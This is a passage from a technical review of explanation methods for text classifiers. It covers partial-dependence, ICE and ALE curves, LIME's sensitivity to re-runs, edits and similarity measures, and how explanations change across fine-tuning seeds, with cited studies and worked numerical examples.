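| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −0.08 |

A researcher who draws the curve from enthusiastic reviews, few of which contain "not", will report that the classifier treats "good" as a positive word. A colleague with a folder of complaints will report that it is slightly negative, and someone in between will find that it has no effect. All three have computed the average correctly for the same classifier. (The step at p = 0.5 equals the LIME coefficient found earlier with equal weights, because half of those versions contained "not".)

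Every row of the table has the same two kinds of ICE curve, one rising by 0.4 and one falling by 0.2, and only the number of each kind changes. Goldstein and colleagues colour ICE curves by the value of a second feature, and colouring these by whether the text contains "not" would separate the two kinds completely. At p = 2/3, where the PD curve is flat, the steps have a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with zero for a word that the classifier ignored.

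A real vocabulary has several thousand words, and a researcher doesn't know in advance which one to colour the curves by. But the researcher can always report the standard deviation of the steps and the share of documents in which the word shifts the prediction in the opposite direction to its average effect. Neither requires more model predictions, because every individual curve has already been computed to get the PD curve.

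Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, proved a limit on how far a PD curve can move when the data change and the model doesn't:

|PD(v) − PD′(v)| ≤ 2B × d

Here B is the largest absolute value the model can return, which is 1 for a probability, and d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the other features. The distance d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 20% of the documents in one set contain "not" and 80% in the other do, d is 0.6 and the theorem's limit on the movement is 1.2, although a probability can move by at most 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every output before applying the theorem reduces B to 0.5 and the limit to 0.6. The largest movement in the table is 0.42, from 0.76 to 0.34.

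Even the tighter limit is useless for real texts. Two samples of speeches will rarely have a speech in common, so the distance between the samples is usually 1, and so is the limit. The theorem shows what the curve depends on, but it can't be used to show that a particular curve is stable. Baniecki and colleagues ran experiments on tables of numbers, in which they deliberately altered the background data. They could drastically change the curves of a diabetes model in most cases, but the curves of a model trained on synthetic data were hard to change.

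### Picking the real plot out of a line-up

Non-parallel ICE curves are direct evidence of an interaction in the classifier, because they plot its exact outputs. They are weaker evidence of an interaction in the process that produced the data, because a flexible model may have fitted an interaction to noise. Goldstein and colleagues designed a visual test for whether that process contains an interaction.

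To test whether a feature interacts with the others, the analyst first fits a model without such an interaction, so that its prediction is a function of the feature plus a function of the rest. The analyst then shuffles the residuals, which are the differences between the real outcomes and this model's predictions, and adds them back to the predictions to create artificial outcomes with no interaction. Next, the analyst trains the original kind of model on the artificial outcomes and draws its ICE plot as a decoy. After making 19 decoys this way, the analyst hides the real plot among them. A viewer who picks out the real plot rejects the hypothesis of no interaction at the 5% level, because a guess would succeed one time in twenty.

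In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to spot among the decoys. Goldstein and colleagues also tested the plot for a neural network that predicted white wine ratings from acidity and other measurements. They admitted that a viewer could easily have confused this plot with a decoy, and they called the evidence of interaction modest, although the plot had looked like a clear interaction without the decoys.

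The test as described assumes a numerical outcome. For labelled documents, the analyst could draw artificial labels at random using the probabilities predicted by the model without interactions. Each decoy also needs a newly trained classifier. Training takes seconds for a bag-of-words model, but a transformer would need 19 rounds of fine-tuning.

### Varying a word's count

A bag-of-words classifier already has one column for each word. With raw counts, the researcher can overwrite the count of one word, such as "refugee", and leave the other columns unchanged. This isn't possible with normalised TF-IDF, because changing one count rescales every other weight in the document.

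The document from the earlier TF-IDF example shows the size of the problem. It contains a common word with a raw weight of 3 and a rare word with a raw weight of 1.85 per occurrence. Suppose a linear classifier has a coefficient of 2 for the common word and 0 for the rare one.

| Occurrences of the rare word | Final weight of the common word | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
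| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

The ICE curve for the rare word falls steadily, although the word's coefficient is zero. In a document whose other words had negative coefficients, the curve would rise. A linear model therefore produces crossing ICE curves, which would count as an interaction between words under the usual rule.

The alternative is to overwrite the finished TF-IDF value without rescaling, which is what happens if a researcher passes the TF-IDF matrix directly to a plotting function. The curve then follows the coefficient, but the squared weights in the altered rows no longer sum to one, so no document could have produced them. It is better to treat the rescaling as part of the classifier and vary the word's count. The curve then includes the effect of the reduction in the other words' weights, but so would the classifier's response to a real text with the extra word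 in it.

Word counts are also sparse. Goldstein and colleagues mark each ICE curve at the case's actual value, so that readers can see which parts are extrapolated. For most words in most documents, that mark would be at zero, so a curve that extends to five occurrences of "refugee" mainly shows predictions for hypothetical speeches.

Averaging does little harm when interactions are weak. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016) describes a sentiment classifier that received only the presence or absence of each word. It summarises the classifier's slopes in a single number per word, with "excellent" and "great" at one end of the list and "worst" and "waste" at the other. A rule that added up these numbers gave the same label as the classifier for 24,907 of 25,000 test texts. Interactions could still have changed the classifier's probabilities without changing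 its labels.

### Varying a computed feature

Some classifiers work from measurements of the text, such as average sentence length or the share of words that appear in a list of positive terms (a lexicon score). *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses a logistic regression with 27 such features to separate human from machine writing. The features include word and sentence lengths, the rate of punctuation and the type–token ratio (the number of distinct words divided by the total), and none depends on what the words mean. On three collections of scientific texts, four formatting features were enough to rank a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text at least 94% of the time.

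When numeric features are computed from the same text, changing one to draw a PD curve while holding the others fixed can produce values that no document could have. For example, if a document has 200 words, 10 sentences and an average sentence length of 20, a program can set the average to 40 and leave the other two numbers unchanged, but no such document can exist. A lexicon score has the same problem in a classifier that also receives word counts, because the score can't change unless the words do.

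*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes one way to reduce this. It starts with a larger pool of features and removes those that are calculated from the same quantities, have a correlation above 0.9, are predicted too well by the other features together, or add almost nothing to accuracy, leaving fourteen. This eliminates the most obvious contradictions, but features correlated below 0.9 can still combine to describe very odd documents, such as a 3,000-word speech in which hardly any word occurs twice.

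Odd documents matter because they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and its output for them is close to arbitrary. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed this with 200 data points close to a diagonal line, so two features nearly always had similar values. A decision tree fitted the points well. But computing the PD curve required combining low values of one feature with high values of the other, where there were no data and the tree's predictions were far too high, which made the curve badly wrong. When he drew new data and trained a neural network 50 times, many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

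A transformer doesn't receive sentence length as an input, so there is no sentence-length value to overwrite. One can instead plot the transformer's output against the sentence length of real documents. Apley calls this a marginal plot and warns that it mixes the feature's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. If members of one party write longer sentences and also talk more about the budget, the influence of budget vocabulary will appear in the plot as an effect of sentence length.

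### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy was the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve. It divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. Within each interval it takes only the cases that really fall there, moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in output. Adding up these averages gives the curve. For a word count, with one interval for each whole number, this becomes

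ALE(v) = Σₖ₌₁…ᵥ mean of [ f(k, rᵢ) − f(k − 1, rᵢ) ] over documents with exactly k occurrences

apart from a constant that centres the curve. Every document stays close to its real state, and the correlated features cancel out because each difference compares a document with itself. In Apley's diagonal example the ALE curves were close to the truth. They are also cheap, taking two queries per case however fine the intervals are. A PD curve with 50 points takes 50.

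The formula for counts never requires the classifier to score a document with an extra word added. The first step of the curve is the average effect of removing the word from documents that contain it once. In the "good" example, the ALE step is 0.4 − 0.6q, where q is the share of documents containing "good" that also contain "not". Suppose that, of 1,000 reviews, 200 contain "not", 100 contain "good" and 70 contain both. The PD step is then +0.28 and the ALE step is −0.02. The PD step averages the effect of "good" over all the reviews, including those whose authors didn't use the word, while the ALE step averages only over reviews that contain it. The ALE step is therefore more relevant to a claim about how a classifier treats a word in actual use.

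ALE also has drawbacks. If a word occurs once in each of ten speeches out of 1,000, ALE has only ten differences to average, while a PD curve would use all 1,000 speeches. The result still depends on the choice of documents, through q instead of p. Apley also thought that neither kind of single-feature curve should be interpreted in isolation when interactions are strong.

Baniecki and colleagues found a further weakness of ALE when they added random noise to the weights of neural networks, layer by layer. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less than the PD curves. They count this as a failed test, because an explanation should change when the model is corrupted. They left out features with only two values, for which they considered ALE unintuitive to estimate, so the result may not apply to the presence or absence of a word.

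### Editing the text for a transformer

For a transformer, the researcher has to edit the text of the documents and run the classifier on each version. Testing one word in 1,000 documents takes 2,000 passes through the network, fewer than LIME uses by default to explain a single text. Deciding what the edited versions should look like is harder than running them.

Deletion is the simplest edit, but it applies only to documents that contain the word, so the result resembles an ALE step more than a PD curve. It can also leave sentences ungrammatical. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of deletion on BERT classifiers in three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for movie reviews, 4.9 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 1.1 for questions about longer passages. Deleting words the way LIME does lowered it by 16 to 26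 points. Some of each drop is expected because the deleted words carried information, but the comparison still favours methods that change one word at a time.

A true PD curve needs every document both with and without the word, so the word has to be inserted into documents that lack it. No position is neutral. In "The minister spoke about the border", adding "refugee" at the end makes the sentence about a border refugee, and adding it after "The" makes it about a refugee minister. Since a transformer responds to position, each placement can also produce a different ICE curve. Trying several random positions and averaging the results at least shows how much the choice matters. In a speech that already fills the 512-token limit, an insertion also pushes other text off the end.

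Replacing a word with another of the same type keeps the sentence grammatical, but the curve then shows the difference in the classifier's output between those two words. Swapping "refugee" for "migrant" could give a different result from swapping it for a third word.

Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021) did something close to this on a large scale in *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*. To test whether a RoBERTa sentiment classifier was biased against words for sexual minorities, they swapped such words with "straight" in sentences from its training data. Running the classifier on every combination of word and sentence was too slow for an interactive tool, so they trained a second model to predict its answers about 450 times faster. The second model predicted that the classifier would label 709 contexts positive with "straight" and negative with "lesbian",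 and the reverse in only 18.

Kumar and colleagues then checked the 709 contexts with the original classifier. Its label matched the predicted one for 65% of the versions with "straight" and 76% of those with "lesbian". The bias is probably real, given how lopsided the counts are, but many of the individual curves behind it are wrong. The count also covers only selected documents, because they kept only contexts that the classifier had originally labelled positive and screened out those where a negative word makes the sentence positive, as in "not bad". They had good reason to do this, but it amounts to setting p to zero in the earlier example. Some of the remaining contexts were strange after the swap, such as "gay to its animatronic roots".

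### Letting a language model fill the gap

A language model can make the edits more natural. In a method called input marginalization, which Pham and colleagues set out to check, BERT proposes replacements for a deleted word, and the classifier's outputs are averaged according to how likely BERT considers each proposal. The baseline for word w in a text is

baseline = Σ_w′ P(w′ | the other words) × f(text with w′ in place of w)

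The word's importance is the difference, in log-odds, between the classifier's original output and this baseline. The classifier receives mostly plausible sentences, with no ungrammatical gap.

The objection is that the list of replacements includes the original word. In "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The original text therefore makes up almost all of the baseline, which can't differ from the original output by more than about 0.02 on the probability scale, so "stepping" gets an importance near zero however much the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues randomised the weights in the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero each time.

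This affects a large share of words. BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time for movie reviews, 59% for the sentence pairs and 65% for the longer passages. Excluding the original word doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining candidates to replace "stepping" have a combined probability of about 0.02 and make the text unnatural, which the method was meant to prevent. Across the measures they considered unbiased, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that infilling was better than simply deleting one word.

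Infilling helped LIME, which deletes many words at once. The test was to remove the 30% of words that each method ranked highest, retrain the classifier on the rest, and measure its accuracy, which should fall further if the method has found the important words. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 77.5% with ordinary LIME and to 70.8% with the infilled version. The infilled version did not agree better with human annotators. The case for infilling is weak for ICE curves, which change one word at a time.

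A larger language model could rewrite each document so that it contains the word naturally. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five ways of editing texts to change a BERT classifier's label. The edits written by large language models read most naturally but often failed to change the label. This would not be a problem for an ICE curve, which can legitimately be flat. But rewriting changes more than one word at a time, which is the same problem that Mihaila and colleagues raised about paraphrases in LIME.

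Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change the classifier's numerical representation of a document to match a text that differs in one attribute, instead of writing that text. Their datasets contain both versions, so they could check the method against real edited texts. The method requires access to the classifier's internals, and it produces no altered text that a reader could check for sense.

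### What researchers have published

ICE and partial-dependence (PD) plots are rare for text. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes them as less commonly used directly on language models, and demonstrates the PD plot on Californian house prices. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that draws both plots without coding, but the program omits features whose values are all unique, which in practice rules out a column of raw text.

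*Predicting Legal Proceedings Status* (2020), for example, draws PD curves for a neural network that classifies Brazilian legal proceedings as archived, active or suspended with 93% accuracy. The network applies nine learned filters to the five most recent texts of each case. A filter's value for a text is the highest cosine similarity between the filter and any token in the text, where a token may be a whole legal phrase. Each PD curve shows the network's average prediction over the test set as one filter's value varies. Raising the value of filter 6, which responds most to "final storage of docket", makes "archived" more likely. Filter 8, whose closest tokens are "incident", "collect" and "paycheck", has a nearly flat curve, and the article concludes that it has almost no impact.

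The first result is plausible, and the network does seem to have learned sensible legal phrases. The conclusion about filter 8 doesn't follow from a PD curve alone, since opposite effects in different cases could average to a flat curve, a possibility only the ICE curves could rule out.

The plots also include documents that could not exist. "Final storage of docket" has a similarity of 0.46 to filter 6 and 0.47 to filter 7, so a text that contains the phrase raises both filters together, but the PD curve raises one and holds the other fixed. The plots' axis also runs to 0.6, although no token in the vocabulary has a similarity to filter 6 above 0.46, so anything drawn for filter 6 beyond that value corresponds to no possible text.

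This network is not a transformer, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much PD curves for fine-tuned transformers vary between subsets of documents. The "not good film" example shows that a curve can change sign from one set of documents to another, but not how often this happens with real classifiers and real corpora. A researcher could measure this with little compute by calculating the same word's ICE curves once on a few thousand speeches, then averaging them by year, by party or in random halves and comparing the results.

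## Repeated runs and small edits: stability with the classifier unchanged

Unlike ICE and PD curves, LIME depends on random sampling, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Several groups have measured how much they differ, and some have also changed a few words of the text to see whether the explanation changes. These studies keep the classifier fixed, so their results don't include the variation that retraining adds.

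### What a second run changes

Burger, Chen and Le (2023) report the fullest measurements for text in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on three datasets: film reviews of about 230 tokens, symptom descriptions of about 29 tokens with 21 possible diagnoses, and gender-bias posts of about 11 tokens. They used ELI5's version of LIME.

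They explained selected documents using 1,000 to 7,000 altered versions of each, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The mean similarity was 71.5% for the film reviews, 84.0% for the symptom descriptions and 82.0% for the gender-bias posts, although neither the text nor the classifier had changed.

These figures probably overstate the noise at the default settings, because the averages include runs with only 1,000 versions. The random error in a regression coefficient shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so those runs are more than twice as noisy as runs with the default 5,000. For film reviews, small changes in the sample size produced very different explanations below about 4,000 versions, while explanations of the shorter texts settled at much smaller sample sizes. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) similarly found that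 LIME's stability fell as event-log sequences grew longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a tree-based model.

### Rank-biased overlap

Burger and colleagues wanted a similarity score that gives more weight to changes at the top of a list and can compare lists containing different words. They chose rank-biased overlap (RBO). Let A_d be the share of the first d words that two lists have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares over all depths. For lists of D words, Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give it as

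RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + … + p^(D−1) × A_D) + p^D × A_D

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. The smaller it is, the more the first few words dominate. The two invented LIME runs from the first section show how this works:

| Depth | Run A adds | Run B adds | Words in common so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refugee | law | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | illegal | border | 0 | 0 |
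| 3 | border | refugee | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | nation | illegal | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | law | debate | 4 | 0.80 |

The top-five overlap of these runs was high (0.8), but their rank correlation was strongly negative (−0.8). RBO falls between these two values but depends on p, rising from 0.18 with p = 0.5 to 0.43 with p = 0.75 and 0.63 with p = 0.9.

If two lists differ only in the order of their first two words, their RBO is p. Burger and colleagues set p to 0.75 for the film reviews, 0.49 for the symptom descriptions and 0.32 for the gender-bias posts. For a gender-bias post, a swap between two nearly tied words at the top of the list could therefore lower the similarity from 1 to 0.32.

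### What small edits add

The same study measured how editing the text affects the explanation. Some edits replaced random words with near-synonyms. Others came from a search that tried replacements for the less important words and kept those that changed the explanation most without changing the predicted label. For comparison, Burger, Chen and Le also reran LIME on the unedited text. The table gives the average share of the top words that remained among the top words, with ranges across the three classifiers.

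| Texts | Top words compared | Plain re-run | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Gender-bias posts | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

Re-running LIME on the same film review replaced, on average, nearly one of the top five words in the explanation. Randomly editing the review replaced only slightly more. Someone who compared explanations only before and after a random edit would have attributed the whole change to the edit, when most of it was sampling noise.

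The order of the words was less stable than the list. Between plain re-runs on film reviews, the rank correlation of the top five words averaged 0.66 for DistilBERT, 0.52 for BERT and 0.48 for RoBERTa, with negative correlations counted as zero. A claim such as "the classifier relied most on X, followed by Y" therefore needs more support than an unordered list of five words.

When a search chose the edits to film reviews, LIME's explanations lost 8 to 11 percentage points more of their top words than when LIME was simply re-run on the unchanged text, and words moved about twice as far in rank. The effect looks real but may be smaller than these figures. The search runs LIME on each candidate edit and keeps the one whose explanation is least similar to the original. Unless every run uses the same random draws, the search will favour candidates whose explanations differ partly by chance. It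 also had to push at least one top word down the ranking. Re-running LIME on the final edited text with several new seeds would separate the effect of the edit from chance variation.

On the gender-bias posts, random edits changed the explanations nearly as much as chosen ones did. These edits weren't small, because the rules allowed at least three replacements in any text, and three words are more than a quarter of an 11-word post. The random replacements also changed the posts' meaning more than the chosen ones did, so the classifier may have responded differently to the altered posts.

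### Why another study called LIME stable

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, concluded that LIME is "relatively stable" and that the classifier is the more likely source of fragile explanations. They tested explanations of three kinds of neural network, including BERT, on four datasets. LIME's rankings changed when they added random noise to the numerical representations of the words, and changed more as the noise increased. Adding noise to the classifier's output probabilities instead had no effect on the rankings.

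That second result may be true by construction. Their formula adds a random amount to each label's probability and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If every altered version of a text receives the same random amounts, the formula just shifts and stretches the outputs, so all of LIME's coefficients change by the same factor and keep their order. If each version received its own noise, the result would be very surprising, because the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1 and probabilities range from 0 to 1.

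Tang and colleagues' other argument is based on the condition number of LIME's regression, which measures how much the regression can magnify errors in its input. They simulated the regression 500 times for a 20-word text with 200 altered versions, and the condition number was below 7 every time. For texts of up to 40 words, it was mostly below 13. They cite 30 as the level below which a system counts as well conditioned.

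Both findings can hold, because a well-conditioned regression doesn't magnify noise but doesn't remove it either. A classifier's outputs rarely fit a linear model exactly, so each random sample of versions has a slightly different best fit. The LIME package's sampling scheme allows a rough estimate of the resulting variation. A word is present in half of the versions, which gives its presence a variance of 1/4. Of this, 1/12 is shared with the other words, because a version that has lost most of its words has probably lost this one too. That leaves 1/6, so for a long text and a wide bandwidth, the standard deviation of a coefficient between runs is about

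σ ≈ r × √(6/n)

where n is the number of versions and r is the typical gap between the classifier's output and the linear model's prediction.

Suppose r is 0.1 and n is 5,000, so σ is about 0.0035. A word with a coefficient of 0.15 will stay at the top of the list, but two words with coefficients of 0.020 and 0.018 will appear in the wrong order in about a third of runs. A long review probably has many words with coefficients this close together, and the condition number doesn't measure how close they are.

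The formula also implies that σ is 3.2 times as large with 500 versions as with 5,000, and five times as large with the 200 that Tang, Chen and Ji used. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) had reported that simple word swaps could change LIME's explanations. Burger and colleagues object that this work greatly overestimated LIME's instability because it used only 500 versions. They add that it allowed edits to the top-ranked words themselves, which naturally change the list. The objection about sample size is convincing for long texts but weaker for short ones, since Burger and colleagues' own explanations of short texts were quite stable with far fewer versions than the default.

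### The choice of measure can decide the result

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for damaging edits with nine similarity measures, using DistilBERT and batches of 50 texts. An edit succeeded if it lowered the similarity below a threshold. The results below are for gender-bias posts with a threshold of 50%.

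| Measure guiding the search | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Jaccard index, weighted by LIME coefficients | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% |
| Spearman's footrule (how far words move in the list) | 83% |
| Jaccard index (shared words ÷ all words in either list) | 88% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% |

Small edits to a text can appear to change its LIME explanation every time or never, depending on the measure used to compare explanations. Burger and colleagues consider rank-biased overlap (RBO) a good compromise and Kendall's tau useless here, because LIME's sampling noise alone is enough to produce a change in tau.

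But their formula for Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, whereas the standard version compares the order of pairs of words. With their formula, a single new word at the top pushes every other word down one place and the similarity drops to zero, even though the other words keep their order. The conclusion about Kendall's tau therefore doesn't apply to studies that use the standard version.

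Several of the measures also count the edit itself as a change in the explanation. If an edit replaces "vomit" with "puked", the explanation of the new text can't contain "vomit", so these measures count a lost word even if the classifier treats the two words identically. When the 2025 study gave partial credit for synonyms, the success rate on the gender-bias posts fell from 88% to 0% for the plain Jaccard index and from 83% to 2% for the footrule, but stayed at 40% for RBO with p = 0.5. Much of the apparent instability under the Jaccard index and the footrule therefore came from the word substitutions themselves.

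*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* looked for the fewest replacements that would push the similarity below a threshold. On 20 texts from each of two collections, it compared the earlier step-by-step search with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate edits over several generations. With RBO at p = 0.5 and a threshold of 50%, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 50% of the symptom descriptions, compared with 22% for the earlier search. On the gender-bias posts, the success rate rose only from 45% to 47%, and the genetic algorithm took about 250% more time per text.

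Sometimes a single replacement was enough. In one symptom description, replacing an adverb with a synonym cut the similarity to 49%. With p = 0.5, the similarity would fall about as far if the top two words traded places, which can happen in a plain re-run when they are nearly tied. Counts of "minimum edits" therefore need the same comparison with re-runs as the earlier results.

### Indices for repeated runs

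Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores computed by running LIME several times on the same case. They used ten runs on a credit-risk model and noted that the scores also apply to text if LIME fits a ridge regression. One of these, the Variables Stability Index, is the average top-k overlap over all pairs of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead averages Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs, for images of documents.

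The Coefficients Stability Index measures how consistent each feature's coefficient is across runs. For each feature, it takes the 95% confidence interval from every run that selected the feature and calculates the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. The index is the average of these shares over all features. If the regression's standard errors are correct, two such intervals overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. A user with far too few samples could therefore score nearly 100% even though the coefficients vary widely between runs. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs is easier to interpret.

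Users can also make LIME more stable by widening the bandwidth. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) reports that doing so made explanations more stable on a small numerical dataset but lowered the linear model's R². Its tool looks for the widest bandwidth that still reaches an R² chosen by the user, such as 0.9. For text, changing the bandwidth can also flip the sign of a word's weight, so a user who widens it until the runs agree may get a different explanation rather than a more precise version of the original.

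Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure stability by whether the scores of different features can be told apart. They run the explanation method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area where their distributions overlap to the total area the two cover. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance apart (0.9 in their experiments).

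For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, their formula implies that a distance of 0.9 requires the average scores to differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. The two features would then appear in the wrong order in about 3% of runs. In the earlier example, where σ was 0.0035, the coefficients of two words would have to differ by more than 0.009.

The method can also test whether a group of top features scores clearly higher than the rest, whatever their order within the group. In data on customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features scored clearly higher in about 60% of cases, and its top four in only about 30%. It makes sense to cut a list at a gap in the scores, because a fixed top five or top ten may separate tied features. Conti and colleagues tested the method only on tables of numbers.

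The variation between re-runs also provides a baseline for judging other changes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands in the input to an income classifier and measured how much the explanations changed. He compared this with the "seed-noise floor", the variation between re-runs when nothing else changes. With 5,000 samples, LIME's coefficient for age moved by more than the floor in only two of six conditions. The movements in the other four were no larger than a user would see by re-running LIME, but they may still be real, because he used the same random draws for exact ages and age bands, which removes much of the noise.

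### Getting a ranking to settle

A user can start with two runs of 5,000 versions each, using different seeds, and keep doubling the sample until both runs give the same result for the words to be reported. Fixing one seed lets others reproduce the output exactly, but it hides the variation between seeds without reducing it. Burger and colleagues didn't test samples much larger than the default, but the convergence theorem implies that the estimates for any words with different target coefficients will eventually separate as the sample grows.

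Averaging ten runs of 5,000 versions of the text each is about as precise as one run of 50,000, and the spread across runs also shows how much each coefficient varies. Averaging the coefficients is better than averaging their ranks, because ranks discard the size of the gaps between coefficients.

Some gaps between coefficients are too small to justify the computation needed to resolve them. Separating the words with coefficients of 0.020 and 0.018 by 2.7 standard deviations would take about 107,000 versions of one text, while reporting them as tied requires no more computation.

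## Retraining: stability across seeds and training samples

With enough computation, LIME's ranking for one classifier will stabilize, but a second classifier, trained the same way and just as accurate, might produce a different ranking. Researchers who use a classifier only to learn about speakers need to know whether it would.

### Two synonyms, three classifiers

Suppose "refugee" and "asylum" always occur together in a corpus of speeches, mostly in speeches from the left. Three classifiers score each speech by adding up word weights, with higher scores indicating the left. They differ only in how they weight these two words.

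| Classifier | Weight of "refugee" | Weight of "asylum" | Score with both | Score with "refugee" only | Score with "asylum" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each speech in the corpus gets the same score from all three classifiers, so no accuracy test on that corpus can distinguish them. LIME can, because it deletes words independently, creating texts that contain one word without the other. It will list "refugee" for A, "asylum" for B and both words for C. Each list is faithful to its classifier, but a researcher who happened to train A might report, without any support from the corpus, that the left talks about refugees rather than asylum.

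A linear model with a penalty on squared weights will end up at C, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². A neural network can reach the same accuracy in many more ways, and the seed may determine which one it finds. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) suggest that this kind of redundancy, such as several words of praise in one review, is one reason explanations differ between transformers that make nearly the same predictions.

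### Two hundred classifiers of the same articles

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured how much the seed affects explanations. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news. Every run used the same 8,000 articles from the website of RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, and only the seed changed. The seed here also determined which neurons the training procedure randomly switched off.

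Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The 100 models with the closest accuracies scored between 95.0% and 95.7%. These differences are too small to show, with this test set, that any of the 100 was better than another.

To explain the models, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output value back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs until every token has a share. They compared different models' explanations of two short news passages on which the models agreed. The correlation between explanations was 0.15 for one passage and 0.39 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. Keeping only the 50 most accurate models raised these figures to 0.18 and 0.47, but the confidence intervals overlap with the earlier ones. Picking the most accurate model therefore doesn't guarantee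 a typical explanation.

A reader could also see the differences. Three models trained with different seeds all correctly labelled a news report about a parliamentary motion. Two of them emphasised punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, while the third emphasised the words for "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A researcher might conclude from the first two that news has a distinctive way of quoting people, and from the third that news is about institutions.

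Two passages of about 50 tokens are a small sample, so these correlations show that explanations can vary this much, not that they usually do.

For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 features of each article, such as its adjectives, first-person pronouns and quotation marks. The model's accuracy was 88.9%, and refitting it gave identical explanations every time. Any such linear model would give identical explanations when refitted to the same articles, so the result doesn't show how the explanations would change with different training articles.

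The logistic regression gave perfectly repeatable explanations, but the patterns it had learned carried over less well to another Belgian newspaper, *Le Soir*. On 1,000 *Le Soir* articles, the regression's accuracy fell to 76.8%, while the best CamemBERT model still reached 90.5%.

### When one word decides the label

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, looked at which tasks produce stable explanations. They fine-tuned 200 models per task, changing only the seed, and selected models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy. They again used LRP to explain texts that all the selected models labelled alike.

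Their measure is the mean correlation with the mean explanation. For m models, let eᵢ be the list of word scores from model i, and let ē₋ᵢ be the average of the other models' lists. Then

agreement = (1/m) × Σᵢ corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ)

These values are higher than correlations between pairs of models because averaging removes much of the noise from one side of the comparison. If all explanations have similar spread and every pair has a correlation of ρ, each explanation's correlation with the mean of many is about √ρ. On this scale, the earlier pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 would be about 0.39 and 0.62.

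The first task used 10,000 ten-word sentences. Half contained the name "John", and the other half were the same sentences with "James" in its place. Every model reached 100% accuracy, and agreement between their explanations was close to 1, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered agreement only slightly. Training randomness therefore doesn't always make explanations disagree, and LRP can identify the decisive word when there is only one.

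Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, which by the square-root rule implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between two individual models. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but an explanation that scores the words in a text can't score a missing word.

Even the texts in this class contained a cue, because replacing a name with a random word often makes a sentence odd. Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, a master's thesis that preceded the article, reports that the substituted word had the highest relevance in the models' average explanation. When he instead deleted the name from 50-word texts, agreement averaged about 0.6.

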